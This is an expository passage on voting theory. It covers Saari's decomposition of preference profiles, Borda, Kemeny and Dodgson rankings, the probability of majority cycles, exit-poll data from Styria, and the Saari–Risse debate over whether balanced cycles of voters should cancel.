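The Condorcet part for three alternatives comes from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. To extend this to more alternatives, Saari writes them around a disk in the order of some ranking, turns the disk one place at a time, and reads off a ranking after each turn. With four alternatives, starting from ABCD gives the *Condorcet four-tuple* ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each alternative takes each place once, so all four tie under every positional rule. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, each by 3 to 1, while A ties C and B ties D.

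For n alternatives, Saari and Merlin show that an alternative beats the one s places behind it on the disk by n − s votes to s when s is less than n/2. With six alternatives, each beats the next by 5 to 1 and the one after that by 4 to 2, and opposite alternatives tie. Cycles in larger tuples can therefore have much more lopsided majorities than the two-to-one majorities of three voters.

A Condorcet profile differential adds one voter for each ranking in such a tuple and removes one for each reverse ranking. For n alternatives there are (n − 1)!/2 of these differentials, which gives one for three alternatives, three for four and twelve for five. The three differentials for four alternatives come from ABCD, ABDC and ACBD. Their majority cycles are mutually perpendicular, so they span the three cyclic dimensions. The five voters' cyclic part is 1½ times the cycle A, B, C, D plus the cycle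 A, B, D, C, where each cycle has margins of one vote. With five alternatives, the majority cycles of the twelve differentials lie in only six dimensions, so they are linearly dependent and the coefficients are no longer unique.

As with three alternatives, only the Basic and Condorcet parts of a profile affect the pairwise margins.

### When an alternative drops out

A Condorcet four-tuple is no longer balanced when one alternative is removed. Without D, the four ballots become ABC, BCA, CAB and a second ABC. The first three form a balanced cycle, but the extra ABC ballot brings the Borda scores of A, B and C to 5, 4 and 3, so the ranking is ABC. Removing A gives BCD, removing B gives CDA, and removing C gives DAB. Each time, the alternative just behind the removed one on the disk comes first.

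A part of the profile that no positional rule registers among four alternatives thus acquires a Basic component among three. This is why the Borda ranking can change when someone withdraws, and the change can be drastic. Eleven voters have these ballots:

| Ranking | DBCA | ABDC | CABD | CBAD | ADBC | ADCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The Borda ranking is ABCD, with 18, 17, 16 and 15 points. If D, who came last, withdraws, the ranking of the others reverses to CBA, with 12, 11 and 10 points. If C then withdraws, A beats B by 6 to 5.

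Such reversals can occur with any number of alternatives. Saari and Merlin report that for any choice of rankings, one for each set in a nested chain such as {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, some profile has those Borda rankings. Row sums give a short proof. Suppose the margins among A, B and C are fixed, and D joins. Each of the first three alternatives has a new row sum equal to its old one plus its margin over D, so we can give them any new row sums by choosing those margins. D's row sum is then minus the total of the other three, because the row sums in any table total zero. The four alternatives can therefore have any row sums that total zero, whatever the margins among the first three. Doubling all the margins, if necessary, makes them even, and by McGarvey's theorem some profile has those margins.

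Borda rankings of different sets can vary less freely when the sets overlap without being nested. With four alternatives, each pair belongs to two sets of three, so A's row sums in the three sets of three that include A add up to twice A's row sum among all four. If A comes first in all three sets, each of those row sums is positive. A's row sum among the four is then positive too, so A cannot come last.

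Plurality has no such limits. Four alternatives form eleven sets of two or more, and Saari's 1985 paper proves that plurality can rank each set in any way, whatever the rankings of the others. For example, one profile gives ABCD for all four alternatives, the reverse order for every set of three, and the original order for every pair. The Borda rule cannot do this, because A wins every pairwise vote and so has a positive row sum in every set. Saari also proved that every other choice of positional rules can produce all the lists of rankings that the Borda rule can, and more. *The Borda dictionary* (Saari 1990) characterises all the lists that the Borda rule can produce.

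The Kemeny rule is more consistent when alternatives withdraw. When the majorities form a ranking, its result for any smaller set is that ranking without the withdrawn alternatives. When there are cycles, Saari and Merlin divide the alternatives into *layers*, so that every alternative in a higher layer beats every alternative in a lower one. A layer has either one member or at least three. The Kemeny rule always ranks higher layers above lower ones, and a withdrawal from one layer does not affect the order within another. The Copeland rule also ranks higher layers above lower ones, but it ties all the members of a three-member layer and produces two tied pairs in a layer of four.

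Within a layer, the Kemeny ranking of the remaining alternatives can change when one withdraws. Saari and Merlin take a Basic part that ranks the alternatives ABCD and add γ copies of the Condorcet differential for ABCD. If the Basic part is 3B_A + 2B_B + B_C, the Kemeny ranking of all four is ABCD for every positive γ. If B withdraws, the ranking is ACD when γ is below 15 and CDA when γ is above 15, so A can fall from first to last.

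Saari and Merlin conclude that voters should trust the Borda ranking of the full field over its rankings of smaller sets, because withdrawals let the Condorcet part affect the result. But the full field is usually itself a subset of the alternatives that could have been nominated, and by the row-sum argument, adding one that finishes last can still reverse the order of the rest.

### Dodgson's rule and the Kemeny ranking

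Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed a rule in the 1870s for elections without a Condorcet winner. For each alternative in the majority cycle, one counts the swaps of neighbours on voters' ballots that would make her the Condorcet winner. The alternative who needs the fewest swaps wins. Ratliff (2002), in *A comparison of Dodgson's method and the Borda count*, illustrates the rule with 30 voters:

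| Ranking | ABCD | CDBA | ADCB | DCAB | BDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. B loses only to A, by 14 to 16, so B needs only two swaps to beat every other alternative. A needs three, D six and C nine, which makes B the Dodgson winner. The Borda and Kemeny rules both put A first and B second.

With three alternatives, Dodgson's rule elects the Kemeny winner. With four or more, the two rules can conflict, because the Kemeny rule selects the nearest complete ranking, while Dodgson's requires only a Condorcet winner and allows a cycle among the other alternatives. Ratliff (2001), in *A comparison of Dodgson's method and Kemeny's rule*, explained this conflict geometrically and proved that the Dodgson winner can appear anywhere in the Kemeny ranking, including last. His 2002 paper proves the same for the Borda ranking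 and for the ranking under any other positional rule.

Ratliff's construction starts with a purely cyclic block built from three Condorcet differentials. A beats B by 12, B beats C by 24, C beats D by 20, D beats A by 8, C beats A by 4 and D beats B by 12. Each candidate's margins sum to zero, so the Borda rule gives a complete tie, as does every other positional rule. Dodgson's rule counts only defeats. A loses by 8 and 4 and wins the Dodgson election because she needs only eight swaps, while B needs 14, C needs 13 and D needs 11. If the block is multiplied by a large enough number, adding a small Basic part can put A in any position under the positional rules while she still wins the Dodgson election.

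The same block explains the conflict with the Kemeny rule. The rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC each reverse majorities with margins that total 24, and every other ranking has a higher total. A, the Dodgson winner, is first, last, third and second in these rankings, respectively. A small Basic part that favours one of the four breaks the tie, so the Kemeny ranking can put A in any position.

The Dodgson winner can come last in the Kemeny ranking, as an example with 13 voters shows. Five voters rank the alternatives BCDA, four ADBC, two ACDB, one CDBA and one CDAB. A loses to both C and D by 7 to 6. If the voter with CDAB moves A up two places, A beats everyone. Each rival would need at least three swaps, so A is the Dodgson winner. The Kemeny ranking is BCDA, which reverses only A's victory over B, by one vote, and D's victory over B, by three, for a total of four votes. The next best ranking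 reverses margins totaling five votes.

Klamler (2004) proved a converse in *The Dodgson ranking and its relation to Kemeny's method and Slater's rule*. He extended Dodgson's rule to rank all the alternatives and showed that the Kemeny winner can appear anywhere in that ranking. Saari also reports Ratliff's result that, with four or more alternatives, the best committee of two by Dodgson's principle need not include the Dodgson winner.

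Ratliff also found that one voter can change the Dodgson winner from A to E without moving either on her ballot. His example has 41 voters and five alternatives. At first, A, B and C form a cycle and beat both D and E, and A needs the fewest swaps in the cycle. E loses to A, B and C by only one vote each, but Dodgson's rule excludes E for being outside the cycle. One voter then exchanges C and D on her ballot. This brings all five alternatives into the cycle, and E wins with two swaps.

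Saari attributes results of this kind to the cyclic terms that the Dodgson and Kemeny rules do not remove. But the alternatives' places can shift unpredictably only because the two rules define closeness differently, and a supporter of either rule can regard the other's definition as mistaken.

### The same split in statistics

Statisticians use the additive and cyclic parts to rank items from incomplete data. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), Jiang, Lim and colleagues consider data like Netflix's film ratings, where 99% of the possible ratings were missing. They connect two films in a network if someone has rated both, and assign each edge an average margin. They fit scores to these margins by least squares, as the Borda rule does, but weight each pair by the number of people who compared it. When everyone has ranked everything, the solution is the Borda score.

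When some comparisons are missing, the decomposition can have a third part. Suppose film A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by a margin of one, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. No three films have all been compared with one another, so no triangle contains a contradiction. But the margins around the loop sum to 4, and they would sum to zero if they were differences between scores. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency *harmonic* and inconsistency around triangles *curl*. Mathematicians call the three-way split the Hodge decomposition. In an election with complete rankings, every loop divides into triangles, so the harmonic part is always zero and the curl part is the cyclic part of the pairwise votes.

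The size of the two inconsistent parts shows how well the ranking fits the margins. The five voters' Borda ranking accounts for 41/54, or 76%, of their squared margins. If the inconsistency is mostly curl, Jiang and colleagues suggest trusting the order of items far apart in the ranking but not the order of close neighbours. For instance, diners' collective preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza even though the diners agree that truffles are better than all three.

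They treat a large cyclic part as a finding about the data that deserves as much attention as the scores, whereas Saari wants to eliminate it because his goal is a ranking. The decomposition produces both the scores and the cyclic part, but neither view follows from it.

### Round trips

For some problems the cyclic part is the useful one. The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to its start. Saari considers cases where the length of a trip depends on its direction, such as a walk to campus that takes 30 minutes downhill and 40 minutes back. The average is 35 minutes, so the walk there has a deviation of −5 and the walk back has a deviation of +5. Deviations change sign with direction, as pairwise margins do, and they split in the same way.

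The additive part sums to zero over any round trip because the differences between scores cancel. For the five voters, the margins from A to B, C, D and back to A sum to 1 + 5 + 1 − 1 = 6, and the cyclic parts alone sum to 2½ + 1½ + ½ + 1½ = 6.

In Saari's example, six cities A to F have 15 connections with deviations of up to 14. Subtracting the additive part leaves two cycles, A→E→C→A with 3 on each leg and A→B→D→A with 2 on each leg. All other connections have length zero. A tour can use at most two legs of each cycle, since a third would close it too early. The tour A→E→C→F→B→D→A uses two of each, so it has the greatest possible total, 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. The reverse tour has the smallest, −10.

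Saari chose an example whose cyclic part is simple. In general, subtracting the additive part leaves the length of every tour unchanged, so finding the best tour is no easier in principle, though the structure may be easier to see. The Kemeny rule has a similar difficulty. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast as the number of alternatives grows, while Borda scores take only addition. Zwicker (2018) traced the difficulty to the cyclic part for a related family of problems, which sort the alternatives into three or more ordered groups. A fast method exists when the margins are purely additive, but the problem is as hard as any in its class when they are purely cyclic.

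## How often the rules disagree: calculated probabilities and recorded ballots

Theorists built or picked most of the electorates described so far because the rules disagree on them. These examples show that the rules can disagree, but not how often they do. To estimate that, one can calculate probabilities from an assumption about how rankings arise, or collect the rankings of real voters.

### The volume of the cyclic regions

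The full cube of pairwise outcomes has a volume of 8. Removing two corners with a volume of 4/3 each leaves 16/3 for the representation cube. The two cyclic regions have a volume of 1/6 each, so together they make up one sixteenth of the representation cube.

If every point of the cube were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be one sixteenth. But some points come from many more profiles than others. McIntee (2015), in *Geometric Ways of Understanding Voting Problems*, a dissertation written under Saari, measures the difference by cancelling pairs of opposite ballots, which do not affect the margins in votes. When no opposite pairs are left, the remaining voters hold at most three rankings, and the margins determine how many voters hold each. The margins also determine the number of removed pairs, q, but not how those pairs divide among the three types (ABC with CBA, ACB with BCA,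 and CAB with BAC). There are (q + 1)(q + 2)/2 possible divisions.

For the 60 voters with the profile (20, 6, 5, 9, 14, 6), cancelling opposite rankings removes 20 pairs of voters and leaves 11 with ABC, eight with BCA and one with BAC. The 20 pairs can be divided among the three pairs of opposite rankings in 231 ways, so 231 profiles of 60 voters have these pairwise tallies. A tie in all three contests comes from 496 profiles, and a unanimous result from only one. Profiles are therefore densest at the centre of the cube and thinnest on its surface.

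After the cancelling, the majorities form a cycle exactly when the remaining voters hold the three rankings of a balanced cycle, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, and each ranking has fewer than half of them. For the 19 voters on whom Borda, Copeland and Kemeny disagree, cancelling leaves six with ABC, five with BCA and two with CAB. The largest group, six, is less than half of the remaining 13, so the majorities form a cycle.

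The remaining voters hold one ranking from each opposite pair, which allows eight combinations, two of which are balanced cycles. With either of those two, the pairwise votes form a cycle when each ranking has less than half of the remaining voters. The possible shares of the three rankings form a triangle, and the points that meet this condition fill its middle quarter. If every combination and every division is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 2/8 × 1/4 = 1/16, however many voters remain.

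### Two models of a random electorate

Most calculations use one of two models. Under *impartial culture*, each voter independently picks one of the six rankings with equal probability. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every profile is equally likely, so 60 voters are as likely to all choose ABC as to split evenly, with ten choosing each ranking.

When every profile is equally likely, the chance of a cycle in a large electorate is exactly 1/16, or 6.25%. Gehrlein and Fishburn found this figure in 1976 by another method. It equals the share of the volume that cycles occupy, even though profiles crowd towards the centre. The crowding doesn't change the result because it depends only on how many voters remain after cancelling, and the chance of a cycle is the same for every such number. McIntee proved that any distribution whose crowding depends only on that number gives 1/16.

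When every ranking of three candidates is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is about 8.8% with many voters. Each ballot adds one step to a random walk in a space whose axes measure the surplus of ABC over CBA, of ACB over BCA and of BAC over CAB. After many ballots, the possible positions form a round cloud, so the chance of a cycle is the share of directions from the centre that lead into a cyclic region, which is arccos(23/27)/2π. The model also produces extremely close elections, with a typical pairwise margin of about a tenth of a percentage point among a million voters.

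In the representation cube, the same cloud is twice as wide along the transitivity plane as along the cyclic axis, because a single random ballot has a variance of 4/3 in every direction within the plane and 1/3 along the axis. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) proves that cyclic margins are the less likely ones for any number of candidates. A ballot with A above B is more likely than not to have A above C too, so majorities for A tend to occur together. Cycles are therefore rarer than they would be if the three majorities were independent coin tosses, in which case a quarter of elections would have one.

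The cyclic part's average share of the margins' squared length grows with the number of candidates. With n candidates it is (n − 2)/(3n), which is 1/9 for three candidates and 4/15 for ten. The chance of a Condorcet winner in a large electorate falls from 91.2% with three candidates to 82.5% with four, 74.9% with five and 51.1% with ten.

The chance that the Borda rule elects the Condorcet winner can also be calculated from volumes. If the majority ranking is ABC, the Borda rule rejects A when 2x_AB + x_AC is less than x_BC. The points that satisfy this have a volume of 2/27, and all points with the ranking ABC have a volume of 5/6, so the Borda rule rejects A in 4/45 of cases. McIntee mistakenly gives the first volume as 13/162 instead of 12/162 (2/27), which lowers the calculated chance of electing A from 91.1% to 90.4%.

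| Three candidates, many voters | Every ranking equally likely | Every profile equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | 8.8% | 6.25% |
| Condorcet winner exists | 91.2% | 93.75% |
| Borda elects her, if she exists | 90.1% | 91.1% |

McIntee stresses how little these figures depend on the model. Any mixture of a distribution that gives the left-hand column and one that gives the right-hand column produces rates between the two. Survey rates in this range would hardly help distinguish the models, and rates far outside it would be evidence against both. This stability is limited because both models treat the candidates alike and make a ranking as likely as its reverse. An electorate with one widely disliked candidate meets neither condition.

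Plurality's success rate varies far more, because it depends on the cancelled pairs. If no pairs cancel, the Condorcet winner always wins the plurality vote too. Near the centre of the cube, almost every voter belongs to a pair, and if all divisions of the pairs are equally likely, each candidate has a one-third chance of winning the plurality vote. McIntee shows that distributions with the same 1/16 chance of a cycle can give plurality any success rate between one third and one.

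A 100-voter example from a chapter he wrote with Saari lies between these extremes. A beats B by 70 to 30 and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 55 to 45. Cancelling opposite rankings removes 30 pairs of voters, so 496 profiles fit the tallies. A wins the plurality vote outright in 460 of them, C, the Condorcet loser, wins in 30, and A and C tie in the other six. In one of the 30, (25, 5, 40, 0, 0, 30), C has 40 first places and A and B have 30 each.

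### The positional rule most likely to elect the Condorcet winner

The *Condorcet efficiency* of a rule is the probability that it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker calculated it for every positional rule in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?*, assuming that all profiles are equally likely. The best rule, which is not Borda's, gives about 0.372 points for a second place (a middle weight of −0.25544 on their scale from −1 to 1).

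Their method reduces the question to comparing volumes in five dimensions. The shares of voters who hold the six rankings are non-negative and sum to 1, so they fill a *simplex*, the five-dimensional counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron. Two flat cuts through its centre mark off the profiles in which A beats B and A beats C. Two more mark off those in which A outscores B and outscores C. These two cuts turn about the centre as s, the value of a second place, changes. The efficiency is the volume inside all four cuts divided by the volume inside the first two. To calculate it, they divided the region into pyramids, divided the base of each pyramid into smaller pyramids, and continued down to triangles. This gives an exact formula for the efficiency in terms of s.

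They did the same for two other targets, agreement with the majority on a given pair and agreement on the entire ranking. Their formulas give these probabilities:

| Rule | Elects the Condorcet winner | Agrees with the majority on a given pair | Reproduces the whole majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 88.1% | 81.3% | 56.1% |
| s = 0.372 | 92.5% | 89.8% | 78.7% |
| Borda | 91.1% | 91.0% | 82.2% |
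| Antiplurality | 63.0% | 81.3% | 56.1% |

Among positional rules, the Borda rule most often matches the majority result on pairs and on whole rankings. The rule that most often matches the majority winner does so 1.4 percentage points more often than Borda, but it matches the whole ranking 3.5 points less often. Cervone and colleagues give a partial explanation. When the majority ranking is ABC, a positional rule can elect A by returning either ABC or ACB. The Borda rule is the most likely to return ABC and plurality is the most likely to return ACB, so a rule between them has the highest total probability of electing A.

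Reversing every ballot turns the result about Condorcet winners into one about Condorcet losers. The rule most likely to rank the Condorcet loser last has s at about 0.628, which is one minus the value for the rule most likely to elect the Condorcet winner.

These findings corrected a proof that Jill Van Newenhizen, Saari's co-author on approval voting, had published in 1992. She argued that Borda's cuts meet at the widest angle, so they enclose the largest volume. A wider angle encloses more of a ball, but not necessarily more of a simplex, whose walls lie at different distances from the centre. When every ranking is equally likely, the profiles of a large electorate form a round cloud, and Borda's rule is the most efficient. The choice between Borda's rule and s = 0.372 therefore depends on which model one believes and whether one accepts the Condorcet winner as the standard, which Saari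 does not.

### Presidential elections without rankings

Alexander Tabarrok applied Saari's geometry to the 1992 American presidential election, and he and Lee Spector applied it to the 1860 election. Voters in elections like these choose only one candidate, so the official count fixes only the plurality end of the procedure line, and the analyst has to estimate the rest.

The results depend heavily on the estimates. In 1992 Bill Clinton won 43.0% of the vote, George Bush 37.4% and Ross Perot 18.9%. If every Clinton and Bush voter ranked Perot second, he would win under the Borda rule, with 59.1 points per hundred voters to at most 52.5 for Clinton. If none did, he would come last. If Perot's own voters divided equally between the other two, then to win he would need about 81% of the Clinton and Bush voters to rank him second. Under approval voting, his total could be anywhere from 18.9%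 to 100%, so Tabarrok's conclusion that Perot could have won under that rule is only a claim about what was possible. Such a study can show which results are compatible with the recorded votes and how much the result under each rule depends on the estimated ones. It cannot show what voters would have done under another rule, since parties and voters would have adapted to it.

### Two exit polls in Styria

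Exit polls can ask for complete rankings. Klamler (2024), in *An Analysis of the Styrian Parliamentary Elections in 2015 and 2019*, presents joint work with Andreas Darmann, Julia Grundner and Manuela Puster on two elections in an Austrian state. About 1,000 voters took part in each poll, outside several polling stations. They ranked the parties, marked those they approved of and rated each from −20 to +20. In 2015, with eight parties, a third of the rankings were incomplete, and the researchers completed them with a statistical model. In 2019, with six parties, only 7% were incomplete.

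In the 2015 data, all eight rules that Klamler lists put the Social Democrats (SPÖ) first and the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) second. In 2019 the Greens came first under every rule except antiplurality, which put them fourth and the ÖVP first. The liberal party NEOS came last under plurality, second in the pairwise votes and fourth under the Borda rule. The right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) was fourth under plurality and last in the pairwise and Borda rankings.

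For three of the 2019 parties, Klamler gives the full profile and its decomposition. With the SPÖ as A, the ÖVP as B and NEOS as C, it is

(91, 234, 184, 125, 150, 88) = −13.3B_A − 51.7B_B + 18.7R_A + 28R_B − 3.7C3 + 145.3K.

The SPÖ has 325 first places to 309 for NEOS and 238 for the ÖVP. But NEOS has 384 second places to the SPÖ's 272, so it overtakes the SPÖ once a second place is worth more than 1/7 of a point. NEOS is also the Condorcet winner, by 459 to 413 against the SPÖ and 543 to 329 against the ÖVP. The disagreement comes mainly from the Reversal part, which accounts for 46% of the profile's squared length when the Kernel part is left out. The Basic part accounts for 54% and the Condorcet part for half of one percent.

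This Condorcet part is no larger than chance would produce. It comes from a difference of 22 between the 425 voters who hold ABC, BCA or CAB and the 447 who hold the other three rankings. A random sample of 872 voters from an evenly split population would typically show a difference of about 30. The difference would have to exceed 160, twice NEOS's lead of 80 Borda points over the SPÖ, to change the majority ranking without changing the Borda scores.

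Klamler also uses the components to describe the parties. A large positive Basic coefficient identifies a popular party. A large positive Reversal coefficient suggests a polarising party, with many first and last places, and a large negative one suggests a party that most voters put in the middle. Here NEOS is the middle party, ranked second on 44% of the ballots.

Other groups of three parties gave less stable results. Among the FPÖ, the Greens and the Communists (KPÖ) in 2015, the FPÖ wins the plurality vote, the Greens win when a second place is worth between 0.015 and 0.871 points, and the KPÖ wins above that. Two voters could have changed the plurality winner. Among the SPÖ, the KPÖ and NEOS in 2019, the SPÖ beat the KPÖ with 51.6%, NEOS beat the SPÖ with 52.6%, and NEOS beat the KPÖ with 50.4%. If about 0.4% of the voters had switched from NEOS to the KPÖ in the last of these votes,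 the three near-ties would have formed a cycle, with the outcome close to the centre of the cube. For a cycle among the SPÖ, the ÖVP and the FPÖ, 36% of the voters would have had to change their minds.

The polls are also evidence against the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Only 227 of the 720 possible rankings of six parties occurred in 2019. If about 900 voters had each picked a ranking at random, more than 500 different ones would have appeared.

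The respondents were not representative of the state's voters. In 2019 the Greens came first among them under plurality, but in the official count the ÖVP won with about 36% of the vote and the Greens got about 12%. The polls can show how different rules treat the same real ballots, but not who would have governed Styria under another rule. Roughly 13% of the 2019 respondents also voted strategically, which was enough to change the plurality ranking in the data. Two elections are too few to estimate how often the rules disagree.

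Larger collections of elections give similar results on cycles. Klamler cites work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, who compared election data with the theory's pessimistic predictions and often did not find the predicted problems. But researchers have reported cycles in legislatures. Harrison-Trainor lists amendments to a farm spending bill in the US House of Representatives in 1953, votes in the Swedish parliament and a decision by the Norwegian national assembly. These cases show that cycles occur in practice but not how often, because researchers have more reason to report a cycle than an ordinary vote.

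### Ballots that leave candidates out

Many places now hold elections in which voters rank the candidates, but most let voters stop after one or two names. In *Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting*, Duchin and Tapp (2026) study such ballots from more than 1,000 local elections in Scotland. They treat each ballot as a point and look for blocs of voters whose points lie close together. A ballot's coordinates are its pairwise preferences in one version, as in the representation cube, and its Borda points in the other. They cite Saari's geometry but do not split profiles into his parts.

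The two versions often found the same central ranking for a bloc and nearly the same blocs. The method also mostly grouped candidates by party, without using party labels. The agreement between the two versions suggests that pairwise and positional information seldom conflict within groups of like-minded voters. It does not show how often the Borda and Condorcet winners differ, because a conflict can arise when blocs combine.

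Saari's theory assumes complete rankings, but with partial ballots someone has to decide how many points an unranked candidate gets. Duchin and Tapp give unranked candidates no points, the *pessimistic* convention, because it fits a network in which each small change to a ballot is one step. The *averaged* convention divides the remaining points equally among the unranked candidates. Suppose that five voters name only C, three vote ABC and three vote BAC. C loses to both A and B by 5 to 6, which makes C the Condorcet loser. If first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points and unranked candidates get none, C wins with 10 points to 9 each for A and B. With averaging, A and B have 11.5 each and C comes last. The theorem that the Borda rule never ranks a Condorcet loser first therefore depends on complete ballots or on averaging.

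### Rankings of laboratory samples

The decomposition also applies to data that involve no voters. For example, a laboratory may measure the strength of several samples of three materials and compare them with *nonparametric* tests that use only the order of the measurements. Bargagliotti and Saari, in *Symmetry of Nonparametric Statistical Tests on Three Samples*, build on Deanna Haunsperger's method of turning such data into a profile, which takes every possible trio with one measurement from each material and treats its order as a ballot. The Kruskal–Wallis test then ranks the materials as the Borda rule does, Bhapkar's V test ranks them as plurality does, and the Mann–Whitney and Wilcoxon tests correspond to pairwise votes. Suppose six measurements are ranked from 1 (weakest) to 6 (strongest), and A has ranks 6 and 1, B has 5 and 2, and C has 4 and 3. The eight trios form the profile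 (2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0), which contains only Kernel and Reversal parts. The Kruskal–Wallis ranking and all three pairwise comparisons are ties, but Bhapkar's test puts A first because A is strongest in four of the eight trios. The decomposition shows that the tests differ here because A has both the strongest and the weakest sample. Whether that should affect the ranking depends on what the laboratory wants to know.

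## Should a balanced cycle of voters cancel? The dispute over Condorcet and Arrow

Among Condorcet's 81 voters, A beats B by one vote, but the Borda rule elects B by eight points. Suppose three more voters arrive with the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC, followed by another three with the same rankings.

| Voters | A:B | A:C | B:C | Borda scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 41:40 | 60:21 | 69:12 | 101, 109, 33 |
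| 84 | 42:42 | 62:22 | 70:14 | 104, 112, 36 |
| 87 | 43:44 | 64:23 | 71:16 | 107, 115, 39 |

Three latecomers produce a tie between A and B, and six make B the Condorcet winner. Each trio gives every candidate one first place, one second place and one last place, so the leads stay the same under Borda and every other positional rule.

Saari holds that such a trio of voters should cancel, since together they treat all the candidates alike. A supporter of majority voting can answer that two of the three prefer B to A, and that the result between A and B should reflect this. With three candidates, all conflict between the Borda and Condorcet rankings comes from the Condorcet part of the profile, so the choice between them depends on whether such trios should cancel.

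### From a tie to a cancellation

Both sides agree that the trio on its own must produce a tie, and *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose a rule ranked A above B. Rename the candidates so that A becomes C, C becomes B and B becomes A. The ballots ACB, CBA and BAC become CBA, BAC and ACB, which are the same three ballots cast by different voters. A rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike must therefore also rank C above A and, after a second renaming, B above C. These three results form a cycle, so the rule cannot rank A above B. The same argument rules out ranking B above A.

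The Copeland rule declares a tie here, and the Kemeny rule returns ACB, CBA and BAC as equally good. But a group that ties when it votes alone may still affect the result when it joins other voters. The conclusion that the trio cancels requires a further premise about merging electorates, which the Copeland and Kemeny rules do not satisfy.

If balanced cycles cancel, Condorcet's own electorate loses ten trios of ABC, BCA and CAB voters and one trio of ACB, CBA and BAC voters. That leaves 20 voters with ABC and 28 with BAC. All 48 put C last, so the election becomes a two-way race, which B wins by eight votes, exactly the Borda lead. This illustrates Saari's view well. However, the 33 removed voters preferred A to B by 21 to 12, and A's 41 to 40 win over B in the full electorate depended on them.

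The philosopher Mathias Risse objects to cancelling balanced cycles in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005). He accepts that opposite ballots such as ABC and CBA should cancel, because each pairwise opinion then loses one vote. The cycle ACB, CBA and BAC ranks each candidate first, second and third once, but removing it takes two votes from "B over A" and only one from "A over B", and the other two pairs are equally lopsided.

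Risse proposes that removing a *balanced* set of ballots should not change the outcome. A set is balanced if, for every pair of candidates X and Y, as many ballots rank X above Y as Y above X. With three candidates, balanced sets are made up of pairs of opposite ballots. With four, a balanced set may contain no opposite ballots, as with ABCD, CBAD, ADCB, DBCA, BDAC and CDAB, which split 3:3 on every pair. The Borda and Kemeny rules both meet Risse's criterion, but of the two only Borda also lets cyclic trios cancel.

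Saari goes further because the trio gives no candidate an advantage. Risse replies that this shows fairness to candidates, whereas Saari had set out to find the will of the voters. It makes sense to let the trio cancel when measuring how high each candidate ranks on the ballots, but not when measuring how voters divide on each pair. Risse concludes that no neutral reading of the ballots can settle which of these to measure.

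The disagreement is also about whether distances on the ballot should count. The voter with ACB puts A two places above B, while the voters with CBA and BAC each put B one place above A. Treating these three ballots as a tie between A and B, even within a larger electorate, lets one two-place preference offset two one-place preferences.

### Do pairwise votes treat voters as irrational?

Saari has a second argument, which doesn't depend on fairness to candidates. The voters ABC, BCA and CAB produce majorities of 2:1 for A over B, B over C and C over A. If individuals could have cyclic preferences, four other groups of three would produce the same tallies:

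| Three voters | Outcome Saari considers natural |
|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | complete tie |
| ABC, CBA and one voter with the cycle | cycle |
| BCA, ACB and one voter with the cycle | cycle |
| CAB, BAC and one voter with the cycle | cycle |
| Two voters with the cycle, one with the reverse cycle | cycle |

In the middle three rows, two opposite ballots cancel and the cyclic voter decides. In the last row, two cyclic voters outvote one. Pairwise voting returns the cycle in all five cases, which is appropriate in four of them but not in the one where every voter is consistent. Saari concludes that pairwise voting drops the assumption of individual rationality and serves "potential (but non-existent) irrational voters". He makes the same criticism of every rule that disagrees with Borda because of the Condorcet part.

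Pairwise tallies cannot distinguish the five groups, but it does not follow that pairwise voting treats consistent voters as irrational. One could equally say that it treats the cyclic voters as if they had the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

The Borda rule cannot tell the five groups apart either. Its scores are sums of the pairwise tallies, so it returns a tie for all of them, including the four in which Saari considers a cycle natural. Saari himself notes in *Which is better* (2006), his reply to Risse, that the Borda count can be used with cyclic preferences and cancels them. The Borda rule therefore retains no more information about rationality than pairwise voting does. Its advantage is that it gives the result Saari wants for consistent voters, but the dispute is over whether that result is right.

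A profile can have a Condorcet part even when its pairwise tallies show that every voter is rational. If six voters all hold ABC, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 6:0. Only six ABC voters can produce these tallies, even if voters with cyclic preferences are allowed. Yet the profile has a Condorcet part, as does any single ballot.

Risse accepts the argument against a majority rule that only reports a cycle. He denies that it affects the Kemeny rule, which he calls the Condorcet Proposal and which always returns at least one ranking. He argues that if all voters have rankings, there are no irrational voters for the rule to serve, and that any voters without rankings cannot fill in a Borda ballot. Saari answers the last point by showing that officials can compute Borda scores from pairwise votes alone. He and Katri Sieberg have applied this to engineering decisions.

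An example by Saari and Sieberg shows that voting separately on parts of a question can lose information that matters. In a school district with too many students, 350 of 800 voters want to hire teachers but not raise salaries, 300 want to raise salaries but not hire, and 150 want neither. In two separate votes, raises lose by 500 to 300 and hiring loses by 450 to 350, so neither passes, although 650 of the voters wanted to help the teachers.

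Risse answers that the ballots should have offered complete packages, and he supplies rankings for all 800 voters. With A for raises, B for hiring and C for neither, the profile is (200, 100, 110, 40, 210, 140). A beats B by 410 to 390 and C by 440 to 360, and the Kemeny ranking is ABC. Risse does not compute the Borda scores, which are 850 for A, 940 for B and 610 for C. Both rules reject the result of the separate votes, but Kemeny chooses raises and Borda chooses hiring, so the original dispute remains in the revised example.

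### Arrow's theorem from a single trio

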